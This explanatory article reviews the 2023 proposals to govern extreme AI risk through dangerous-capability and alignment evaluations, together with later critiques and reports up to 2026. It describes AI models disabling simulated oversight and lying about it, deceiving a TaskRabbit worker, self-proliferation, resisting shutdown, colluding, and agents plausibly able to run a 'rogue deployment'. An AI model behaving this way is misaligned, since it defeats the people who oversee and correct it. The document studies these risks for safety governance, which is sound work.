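# The 2023 proposals to base the governance of extreme AI risk on model evaluation

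## The 2023 proposals and the problem they addressed

Model evaluation tests an AI model's properties by giving it tasks or questions and scoring what it does. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities proposed using such tests to govern the most dangerous AI systems. Developers would test each new model for the ability and the tendency to cause harm on a very large scale. The results would inform decisions about whether to continue training the model, whether to release it and how closely to guard it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) published the fullest account of this approach, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, in May 2023. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) built a proposal for government regulation around the approach in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

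### General-purpose models and the tests they had

A general-purpose model is a single AI system that can do a wide range of tasks, from translation to writing software. Many of the texts call it a foundation model. Developers build one in two stages, which *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes for the systems behind chatbots. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text from the internet, and the network learns to continue a passage with likely words. Nobody labels the text or specifies which skills the network should learn. In the second stage, someone adapts the network to a particular job with a much smaller set of examples or with written instructions. Typically one company does the first stage and many others do the second, so the maker of a model may know little about how it is eventually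 used. The number of users can also grow very quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT attracted over 100 million in the two months after its launch (Mökander and colleagues, 2023).

Training a model on more data with more computing power lowers its overall error fairly predictably. Its ability to do a given task is much harder to predict. Developers largely find out what a model can do by testing it after training, and sometimes users find out before they do.

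Developers in early 2023 tested their models a good deal. Shevlane and colleagues list the usual tests, which measured gender and racial bias, truthfulness, toxicity (insulting or hateful output) and the recitation of copyrighted text. Others measured accuracy and how well a model handled unusual inputs. These tests addressed harms that researchers had already documented. Mökander and colleagues list such harms, including stereotypes, leaked personal data, misinformation, scams and the environmental damage from computing.

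Most of that testing measures how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use, but a test for large-scale danger has to determine whether the model can perform a given dangerous task at all when somebody tries hard to make it. A chatbot might score very well on toxicity and still be able to break into a power company's network. Very few tests at the time were aimed at harm on that scale, and Shevlane and colleagues proposed extending the existing set of evaluations to cover it.

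### Why rules about uses seemed insufficient

Much of the AI law under discussion set requirements according to how a system was used. The European Union's draft AI Act, the best-known example, listed "high-risk" applications and set requirements for them. This approach makes sense when the danger depends on where a system is used. A technically simple program can do serious harm if it helps the police choose whom to stop, but the same program would not be a concern if it sorted holiday photographs.

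Regulating AI by its application makes less sense where the danger lies in what the model can do. Suppose that a firm uses a general-purpose model to write advertising copy. No legislator would put copywriting on a list of high-risk applications. But if the model is also good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, anyone with access to the same interface may be able to use that skill. Shevlane and colleagues had this gap in mind when they wrote that sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in apparently low-risk domains. Anderljung and colleagues add that rules for hospitals or power stations bind organisations that a regulator can find, whereas criminals and hostile governments do not submit to inspection. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to run, so there were many more possible misusers than makers. A regulator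 who wanted to intervene before harm occurred would have to start with the makers.

Proponents conceded that the argument has a limit. Anderljung and colleagues observed that the harm in a model's output may depend almost entirely on context that the developer cannot see. For example, the same skill at persuasive writing can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. Mökander and colleagues likewise found it methodologically difficult to assess a language model apart from its setting of use. None of these writers therefore proposed dropping rules about uses. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tools for judging both the domain and the model, and wrote about the model because the tools for judging it were missing.

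The contrast with the EU was also less sharp than it looks in hindsight. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts on what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Their paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, noted that the EU AI Act would probably include rules for developers of general-purpose systems too, though this was still in dispute.

### Extreme risk and the frontier

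Shevlane and colleagues use "extreme risk" for harm that would be extremely large in scale, even relative to how widely a model is used. They measure it by the size of the damage (tens of thousands of lives lost, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental harm) or by disruption of the social and political order. Their examples of such disruption are the outbreak of war between states, a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse, and a widespread loss of power by publics, governments and other human-led organisations.

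The second measure is much looser than the first. One can count deaths, at least afterwards, but people disagree about whether public discourse has eroded and why, and a test designer would struggle to say which model behaviour counts as a step towards that outcome. The definition also deliberately excludes two large classes of harm. One is structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how a model interacts with wider social and economic forces, and testing the model alone reveals little about them. The other is harm from models that do important jobs badly, for which the older tests of accuracy were already suitable. That leaves misuse by people and misalignment, in which a model applies its abilities in ways its developer did not intend.

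As evidence that others shared the worry, Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of AI researchers, in which 36% thought it plausible that AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The figure shows that the concern was common in the field, but it doesn't measure how likely such a catastrophe is.

They argue that these risks will in the near term be concentrated at the "frontier". They define a frontier model as one that is close to, or exceeds, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and that also differs from other models in scale, design, or the resulting mix of capabilities and behaviour. The first condition matters because more capable models offer more ways to do harm, and the second because novel models are less well understood. They acknowledge that the definition is loose and that "average capabilities" involves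 many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

Anderljung and colleagues instead define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because several of the precautions they propose have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. Their definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones, such as a drug-discovery program that identified over 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers told it to look for poisons. They would leave such programs to more targeted rules, since the builder of a narrow dangerous tool can usually foresee the harm. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) used a third definition, general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day.

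If "frontier" is defined relative to the best existing models, a model leaves the category once better ones appear, even though its capabilities haven't changed. A definition based on possible danger keeps the model in the category but requires someone to decide what counts as dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that the wording of their definition was not precise enough for a regulator to use.

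### How tests were supposed to reduce risk

Under the proposals, a developer first tests a model, or weaker predecessors of it, for dangerous capabilities and for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. The developer combines the results with other evidence in a written risk assessment. It then uses the assessment to decide whether to continue training, whether to make the model available and under what restrictions, what protection against theft and misuse the model needs, and what to tell regulators, other developers and the public.

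Shevlane and colleagues compare evaluation-based governance of AI with the safety regulation of food, drugs, commercial airliners and cars, which also relies on tools for assessing new products. The comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it was, because those industries have had decades to learn which tests predict harm, while tests for extreme AI risk hardly existed. Shevlane and colleagues themselves called their scheme an ambitious blueprint and evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

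Under the blueprint, risk assessments are to "inform (or bind)" the important decisions, which leaves open whether a bad result must stop a release. If the assessments only inform decisions, a company can weigh a bad result against a competitor's launch date and go ahead. Shevlane and colleagues foresaw that in mature regimes a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator, but in 2023 neither existed for this purpose.

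### Testing in the spring of 2023

Some tests of the new kind were already under way. The most developed came from ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. The team, later renamed METR, lists a public update on this work dated 17 March 2023. It wanted to know whether a language model, joined to software that let it take actions, could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) later called these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation" and built four simple agents to test for them.

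In one exercise the testers used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs. The episode drew more attention than the team had expected. Overall, in its first public report on the method, ARC Evals judged it highly unlikely that casual users of the tested versions could come close to the threshold, provided they could not retrain the model. The condition matters because the team also found that the quality of the prompts and the surrounding software significantly affected what its agents could do.

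Other work was smaller. OpenAI and outside testers examined GPT-4's skill in cybersecurity operations and its ability to buy certain chemical compounds. To measure manipulation, Google DeepMind was developing a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. In February 2023 people working on these questions met twice, for an online discussion of the ideas that went into the Shevlane paper and for a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations, which Steven Adler, Anne le Roux and Jade Leung organised. The proposals of that year were meant for future models but generalised from a handful of experiments on existing ones, which by most accounts did not yet pose extreme risks. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in July that the foundation models then in use did not appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety.

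### The texts and the people behind them

Two earlier papers supplied parts of the scheme. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that developers did not have to choose between publishing their models and hiding them. A developer can keep a model's files private and let people use it through a controlled interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) came out of research on bias in algorithms already used in hiring, policing and welfare. It examined auditing in finance, environmental protection and health, and warned that audits of AI would achieve little unless the auditors had independence and access.

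| Date | Text | Who wrote it | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Shevlane | One author, University of Oxford | Structured access: use of a model without possession of it |
| June 2022 | Raji and colleagues | Four authors, Berkeley and Stanford | Lessons from other industries on outside auditing |
| February 2023 | Mökander and colleagues | Four authors, mainly academics, one of them also at the Centre for the Governance of AI | Linked audits of the company, the model and its applications |
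| May 2023 | Schuett and colleagues | Seven authors, Centre for the Governance of AI | The views of 51 experts on 50 safety practices |
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | 21 authors, 13 of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic | Tests for extreme risk, and their place in a developer's decisions |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | 24 authors from companies, think tanks, universities and a law firm | Safety standards, reporting to regulators and enforcement |
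| October 2023 | UK Government | Government guidance, published days before the AI Safety Summit | Nine voluntary processes for developers' safety policies |

The proposals came from a small circle of people. Seven people co-wrote both the Shevlane paper of May and the Anderljung paper of July, and Jonas Schuett was an author of three of the texts in the table. The documents mostly agree with one another, but their agreement counts for less than it would if they came from seven independent groups.

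Many of the people who proposed the scheme also worked for the companies it would govern. At least eight of the 24 names on the paper by Anderljung and colleagues are listed with an affiliation to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI, although the paper states that authorship implies no endorsement by anyone's employer. Critics later charged that such proposals served the incumbents. The overlap had a practical reason, since in 2023 most of the people who had worked with the most capable models, and had the access to test them thoroughly, were inside the companies. For that reason, Shevlane and colleagues held that nothing could replace a developer's own testing, but they also wanted outside researchers and auditors involved.

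Companies also have an interest in how the tests are designed. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classed nine as work on safety evaluations. Companies have good reason to do this research themselves, because they know technical details that outsiders do not. But as Delaney and colleagues point out, they also have a reason to prefer tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass.

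## Dangerous capability and harmful propensity as joint conditions

A model can cause extreme harm only if it has the ability to do so and either a person misuses it or the model uses that ability harmfully without anyone asking it to. Shevlane and colleagues based their scheme on this division between ability and use. Dangerous capability evaluations measure how capable a model is of causing extreme harm, and alignment evaluations measure its propensity to cause such harm, meaning how far it tends to do so when it has the choice.

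A single experiment can provide evidence about both capability and propensity, which makes them easy to confuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes laboratory tests in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when confronted. This is good evidence that the models were able to do these things, but much weaker evidence that they tend to, because the instruction encouraged such behaviour.

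### The nine capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities and did not claim that the list was complete.

| Capability | What the model could do | Mainly useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems, avoid detection inside a network, plant subtle bugs while working as a coding assistant | Attack |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, even towards false ones, and get them to do things they otherwise would not | Attack |
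| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons, help build new ones, or make discoveries that lead to novel ones | Attack |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence among many competing actors | Attack |
| Deception | Construct believable lies, predict their effect, keep track of what to withhold, impersonate a human | Both |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many dependent steps in unfamiliar settings, and adapt them to obstacles | Both |
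| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks | Both |
| Situational awareness | Distinguish training, evaluation and deployment, and use knowledge about itself and its developer | Evading oversight |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, copy out its own files, earn money and rent computers to run other AI systems | Evading oversight |

The last column is partly interpretive. Shevlane and colleagues classified only four of the nine capabilities. They called cyber-offence, persuasion and weapons acquisition offensive, and gave situational awareness as an example of a capability that would help a misaligned system escape human oversight. The other five entries are inferred from their descriptions of the capabilities. Deception, for instance, could help a fraudster fool a bank's staff or help a misaligned model hide what it is doing from its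 developer.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" leaves generally useful skills, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, out of its list of dangerous capabilities, although both attack and evasion depend on them. It predicts that the most dangerous cases will combine several capabilities, and notes that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing one. A poor result on one test is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe. For example, a model that can plan a cyberattack but is bad at deception might still succeed with help from a skilled human deceiver.

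Still, lack of ability is an obstacle to harm on this scale. Shevlane and colleagues point out that even determined, well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause it. If they fail mostly because they lack skill, a model that supplies it removes much of what has protected the public.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. Testers observe only performance, even though the danger depends on competence.

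### The five behaviours

For the other half of the scheme, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that alignment evaluations examine whether a model:

- pursues long-term, real-world goals that differ from those its developer or user gave it;
- engages in "power-seeking" behaviour;
- resists being shut down;
- colludes with other AI systems against human interests when something induces it to;
- resists malicious users who try to reach its dangerous capabilities.

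The last item is the only behaviour on the list that a developer wants to see. Its inclusion means that alignment tests are relevant to misuse as well as misalignment. A model that refuses to help a terrorist is behaving as its developer intended, and the refusal makes misuse less likely.

None of these behaviours can cause extreme harm unless the system is also capable of carrying it out. Bengio and colleagues recall an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten, hack and expose them. Nobody had intended such messages, so the chatbot was misaligned in the ordinary sense, but carrying out an attack takes far more capability than threatening one in a chat. The drug-discovery program that produced thousands of candidate poisons was the opposite case. It had a dangerous capability but no harmful propensity, and it produced the poisons only because a person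 directed it to.

Whether anyone can test for these behaviours reliably, especially in a model that recognises tests, is a separate and harder problem.

### The condition as logic

Put as a formula, extreme harm requires:

**capability AND (misuse OR misalignment)**

One can turn this into a probability. If misuse and misaligned action are independent of each other, then:

P(harm) = P(capability) × [1 − (1 − P(misuse)) × (1 − P(misaligned action))]

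Here "misuse" and "misaligned action" mean events that actually lead to extreme harm in a model that has the capability, and exclude failed attempts.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model certainly has the capability, and that there is a 1% chance of misuse and an independent 0.5% chance of misaligned action. The chance that neither happens is 0.99 × 0.995, or 98.505%, so the chance of extreme harm is about 1.5%.

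Perfect alignment would still leave the 1% risk from misuse, and stopping all misuse would still leave the 0.5% risk from misalignment. But both risks require the model to have the capability. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that it did, the total risk would fall to about 0.15%, and if it definitely didn't, the total would be zero.

Assuming independence is convenient, but a flaw in training might make a model both easier to misuse and more likely to misbehave unprompted. With numbers this small, the assumption hardly matters, since the total stays between 1% and 1.5% however the two risks are related. Treating capability as something a model either has or lacks is a bigger simplification, because capability comes in degrees. The chance of misuse probably rises with capability, since a more capable model allows less skilled people to succeed.

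The formula also helps sort the tests and safeguards that Shevlane et al. and Anderljung et al. discuss. Tests estimate one of its factors, but the risk falls only when somebody acts on the estimate.

| Test or safeguard | Factor | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluation | Capability | Estimates the factor |
| Training a smaller or weaker model | Capability | Lowers it |
| Alignment evaluation | Misaligned action, and misuse where it covers refusals | Estimates both |
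| Changes to training data or alignment methods | Misaligned action | Lower the tendency to misbehave |
| Refusal training, identity checks, monitoring of users | Misuse | Make harmful use harder or easier to catch |
| Security against theft | Misuse | Keeps attackers from running a copy without safeguards |
| Isolation and limits on network access and tools | Misaligned action | Limit what a misbehaving model can reach |

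### Judging a model by its capabilities first

Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. In the formula, this means setting everything in the square brackets to 1 and considering only capability.

It makes sense to start with capabilities because a developer can test them directly, whereas no test of the model can show who will get hold of it or what they will want. Alignment is a property of the model, but Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment tests to be the hardest to build, because a tester would have to show that the model behaves well in a very wide range of settings, including those where it has a real opportunity to gain influence or avoid being shut down.

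Under the rule, a developer could still deploy a highly dangerous model, but only with both very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. Reassuring results from capability tests make most of this work unnecessary, so if the tests miss a dangerous capability, the later checks may never happen.

The rule will also produce many false alarms. If a regulator applied it to 1,000 models like the one in the illustration, it would classify all 1,000 as highly dangerous, although only about 15 would cause extreme harm. Whether about 985 false alarms are too many depends on the stakes. A 1.5% chance of 20,000 deaths averages 300 deaths per model, which would justify a good deal of inconvenience. But false alarms can still do harm, because the same abilities often have valuable uses. Anderljung and colleagues note that AI that finds software flaws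 could help defenders more than attackers, provided that defenders patch the flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. They also imagine an assistant that can help create vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape the immunity that vaccines give.

One proposed standard would remove some false alarms by counting a capability as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model. For example, a model that repeats instructions for making a certain weapon adds little risk if those instructions are already easy to find.

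Developers have since acted in the spirit of the rule. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would give such help, so some of these cases may have been false alarms, a risk the companies accepted.

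### Controllability, and the risks left out

Anderljung and colleagues also use two assessments, but their second is broader. They assess which dangerous capabilities a model has or could have, and how *controllable* it is, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Tests of controllability might examine whether users find the model's answers appropriate and helpful, and whether the model makes things up, accidentally produces toxic content, refuses harmful requests even when someone tries to trick it, or can deceive its evaluators about its abilities.

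Most of that list concerns the everyday quality of a product. A model that invents a legal citation has failed to do what its user intended, but it has shown no sign of seeking power. The phrase "user or developer" is also ambiguous, since a malicious user and a responsible developer want opposite things from the same request. Anderljung and colleagues evidently side with the developer, because they count a refusal as a success. Their broader term suits a regulator who wants reliable products generally, but it is less precise for extreme risk, because a good average score could mask a rare, catastrophic tendency. They do recommend testing controllability in proportion to a model's capabilities, which is close to the capability-first rule.

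The formula also shows why Shevlane and colleagues set aside structural risks and incompetence. Structural risks can arise without any misuse or misalignment. For example, thousands of firms could hand important decisions to AI systems that work exactly as intended, until people can no longer take the decisions back. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of outcome *passive* loss of control and also keep it apart from their main analysis. Incompetence does not meet the capability condition, because the harm comes from an ability that the model lacks, as when a hospital's model recommends the wrong dose. Setting these risks aside does not imply that the harm would be small.

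### "AI safety is not a model property"

The most direct challenge to the scheme came from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argued that, with a few exceptions, examining a model alone cannot answer safety questions, because safety depends on where and how people use the model.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like an ordinary message about a work deadline. The malicious part is the linked web page or the attachment, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A developer therefore couldn't stop a model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

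They make the same argument about biological weapons. Information about pathogens is already on the internet, they say, and the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. An attacker seeking help with those steps would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology. Disinformation doesn't require false statements. They cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask a completely honest model for accurate summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

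Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must mainly lie outside the model, such as in email scanners and blacklists of web addresses. They think this conclusion applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also accept that models should refuse to produce some content, such as sexual images of children, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They still see some use in alignment and adversarial testing.

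This criticism may count little against Shevlane and colleagues, because the formula already treats misuse as a separate factor and the capability-first rule assumes that misuse will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same assumption, since they hold that someone can always misuse a model. They also recommend something very close to a dangerous capability evaluation, in which testers look for early warning of new offensive abilities, such as automating a whole cyberattack from gathering information to hiding the traces.

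The objection is much stronger against the idea that refusals can make a capable model safe. If harmful requests look like harmless ones, a model can pass the fifth alignment test and still help an attacker who splits up the task. The objection also complicates the capability condition, because whether an ability is "sufficient" for extreme harm depends on what else an attacker needs and on how well society can defend itself, and a test score measures neither. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an OpenAI study of biological threats on these grounds. They approved of its comparison between a language model and the internet, but said it did not test whether AI can help someone obtain a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

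The proponents had already conceded much of this. Shevlane and colleagues listed "factors beyond the AI system" first among the limitations of evaluation. For example, a model might later use more powerful models as tools, or civilisation might prove less resilient than expected. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that regulators must understand not just capabilities but also how they interact with institutions and incentives. They also wanted risk assessments to consider possible defences. But both papers cover testing a model at much greater length than assessing the world around it.

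Cullen O'Keefe, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, replied to the essay in May 2024. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, he argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or the setting where it is used, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. His point is sensible, but it addresses the essay's title more than its argument, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for exceptions.

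Another possible reply is to give the developer the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users should receive outputs that could serve both good and bad ends. A verified vaccine researcher could then get an answer that an anonymous user could not. The title overstates the proposal, which the paper describes as high-level. Verification can establish a user's identity but not their intentions, and it doesn't help once anyone can download the model and run it privately. Even so, the proposal fits the objection fairly well, because it places the defence outside the model.

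### Deployment as a third condition

By 2026 the deployment environment had become a separate condition. Bengio and colleagues say an AI system can escape human control only if it has sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. They describe the environment by its criticality (how important the connected systems are), access (what the AI system can reach, such as the internet or cloud computers) and permissions (what the AI system may do, such as run code or move money). A customer-service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to copy itself than an agent with access to cloud computing, even if both use the same model.

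Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, had co-written the Shevlane paper. Kapoor was in the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, although the report does not necessarily represent individual contributors' views. The third condition accommodates the strongest part of the 2024 objection and keeps the other two conditions, though it would be too much to call it a settlement between the two sides.

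METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) organises its evidence on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a similar way. It covers means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed despite the safeguards). Unlike the 2023 scheme, it assesses companies rather than individual models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Bengio and colleagues had written in February that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. The two judgements are compatible, because a minimal rogue deployment falls well short of people being unable to regain control, but METR's finding makes the February assessment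 less reassuring.

The EU has also adopted the distinction, in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose chairs and vice-chairs included Bengio and Markus Anderljung. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must examine a model's propensities and its "affordances", a term close to access and permissions, as well as its capabilities. The law firm BCLP lists misalignment, unreliable performance, lawlessness and discriminatory bias among the propensities in the code's appendix. This is a much wider category than the one used by Shevlane and colleagues, who had left unreliable performance to older tests.

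Research on measuring propensities has lagged behind. Delaney and colleagues found nine company papers on safety evaluations but only three on power-seeking tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes part of the lag to the lack of a proper mathematical model. In standard models, the chance of success keeps rising with ability. But too much or too little of a propensity such as risk aversion can be a fault, so the paper extends the standard model to tasks where the right amount lies within a range. The first version covered four traits: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a habit of giving opinions on unfamiliar subjects. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since added more, drawn from psychological research on AI.

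These traits are quite different from collusion or resistance to shutdown. Developers' reports show a similar imbalance. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for writing code, compares the model's dangerous capabilities with those of human experts and rival models. Its section on propensities contains one assessment, which tests whether the model contradicts what it has learned. The report describes this assessment as an initial step.

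## Unexpected capabilities and testing during training

Judging a model by its capabilities works only if the developer knows what they are. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that developers would, because dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. They called this the "unexpected capabilities problem."

The 2023 proposals describe three ways a model can come to have unexpected capabilities. An ability can appear suddenly when a developer trains a larger model. A finished model can have an ability that nobody has yet found a way to bring out. And people can make a model more capable after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools.

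### Overlooked abilities and later additions

The best-known overlooked ability was in GPT-3. Many months after OpenAI finished the model, researchers showed that, without any change to the model, it did much better on some problems if the prompt led it to write out its intermediate steps. This is called chain-of-thought prompting. In one version, the user adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. Shevlane and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for abilities that a model has but the research community has not recognised.

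Users may still find a model's other abilities when it is restricted to one product. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that made the model discuss any subject they liked, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

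Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. If he is right, companies will learn of some capabilities only after the public starts using a model, which is a problem for a scheme meant to find dangers before release.

Their paper also lists five techniques that can make a model more capable after release.

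| Technique | What someone does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on data for a particular task | Training on labelled propaganda so that the model can detect it |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Tells the model to work through a problem in steps | Adding "Let's think step by step" |
| External tool use | Lets the model use other software while it answers | A calculator or a search engine |
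| Automated prompt engineering | Has a language model write and search through possible prompts | Asking a model which instruction would have produced a set of example answers |
| Foundation model programs | Builds the model into a larger program | LangChain, a framework for such programs |

Chain-of-thought prompting is on this list, although it is also the standard example of an overhang. Whether GPT-3 could always reason in steps or gained the ability from the prompt matters little to a tester, because a test run before the technique was discovered would have underestimated the model either way.

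Anderljung and colleagues compared a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on the tools available. A reassuring test result can go out of date as the model's tools improve, even if the model itself stays the same. They therefore suggested repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly after release, for example every three months.

Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated the size of these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). For each technique, they asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed to use in training to get the same improvement. For most techniques, it was more than five times as much. The figure is only a rough guide, because they worked from published results rather than new experiments and the gains varied by task. Even so, a fivefold gain is large enough to matter for any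 rule that selects models by how much computation their training used.

### Early warning before and during training

The proponents wanted testing to begin before the model existed. Shevlane and colleagues describe a process with roughly these steps:

1. The developer tests weaker models for early signs of danger. These include models from previous training runs and small experimental models built in preparation for the new one.
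2. It studies how the results change with scale and tries to forecast what the planned model will be able to do. It also looks for unwanted traits that get worse as models grow.
3. It uses the forecast in a risk assessment before training starts.
4. During training, it repeats the tests at regular intervals.
5. If a result is worrying, it responds before the run ends, for instance by changing the training method or settling for a smaller model.

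Step 4 is cheaper than it may sound. Training a frontier model can take several months, and companies commonly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, to see how the training is going. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that it may be sensible to require risk assessments partway through, because a dangerous capability could otherwise spread or grow before anyone had looked for it. (A thief, for example, does not have to wait for the finished model.)

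They also wanted developers to avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next. A standard could limit the computing power used to train a new model to some multiple of that used for the largest model already known to be safe, with an allowance for more efficient algorithms. Smaller jumps should make a new model's capabilities easier to forecast.

The plan depends on warning signs appearing early enough. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined this condition in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They read developers' safety plans as relying on tests for precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones. For instance, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. This approach works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and the gap between them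 is large enough for developers to test the model after the precursor appears but before the dangerous ability does.

If a precursor to a dangerous ability appears 30% of the way through a training run and the ability itself appears at 45%, a developer who tests after each quarter of the run will find neither at 25% and both at 50%. Testing after each tenth would reveal the precursor at 30%, leaving time to respond.

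Barnett and Thiergart point out that no method exists to predict the gap between the appearance of a precursor ability and that of the dangerous one, or even to establish that there is a gap. The two abilities might depend on the same underlying factor and appear together. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers cannot yet rigorously justify relying on precursors, but still think the tests are worth running.

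Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness in their own plan. Some capabilities emerge only at greater scale, which makes it much harder to forecast a large model's abilities from small ones. Performance on some other tasks gets worse with scale before it improves, so a trend fitted to small models could point in the wrong direction. Sudden emergence is one of the main reasons to want early warning, but it also undermines the first two steps of the process meant to provide that warning. Checkpoint tests are less affected because they are run on the large model itself.

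### The evidence for sudden jumps

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic explained that a model's performance on a specific task can change abruptly while its loss, or overall error in predicting text, falls smoothly as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so a sudden change in it barely affects the average.

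They gave three examples from earlier work.

| Models | Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Adding three-digit numbers | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| Gopher, from DeepMind | MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25% | Under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
| Google's program-writing models | Share of generated programs that solve a given problem | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

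Later the same year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It defined an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The most instructive case for a forecaster is Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame and recommended trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM then beat chance with about eight times as much training computation and no such major redesign. The failure of every existing model was weak evidence about the next one, and the developers' explanation for it was wrong.

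Some methods of improving a model also worked only on large models. Chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10²³ floating-point operations, or roughly 100 billion parameters. In one study, training to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but it helped much larger ones. This makes early warning harder, because a developer who tried these methods on small models would have concluded that they were useless.

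Both papers relied on GPT-3's arithmetic results, so they are not independent evidence on that point. GPT-3's 175-billion-parameter version was more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, and with so few data points, gradual improvement can easily look like a sudden jump. Wei and colleagues add that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, because better data can produce it in a smaller model.

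### The "mirage" critique

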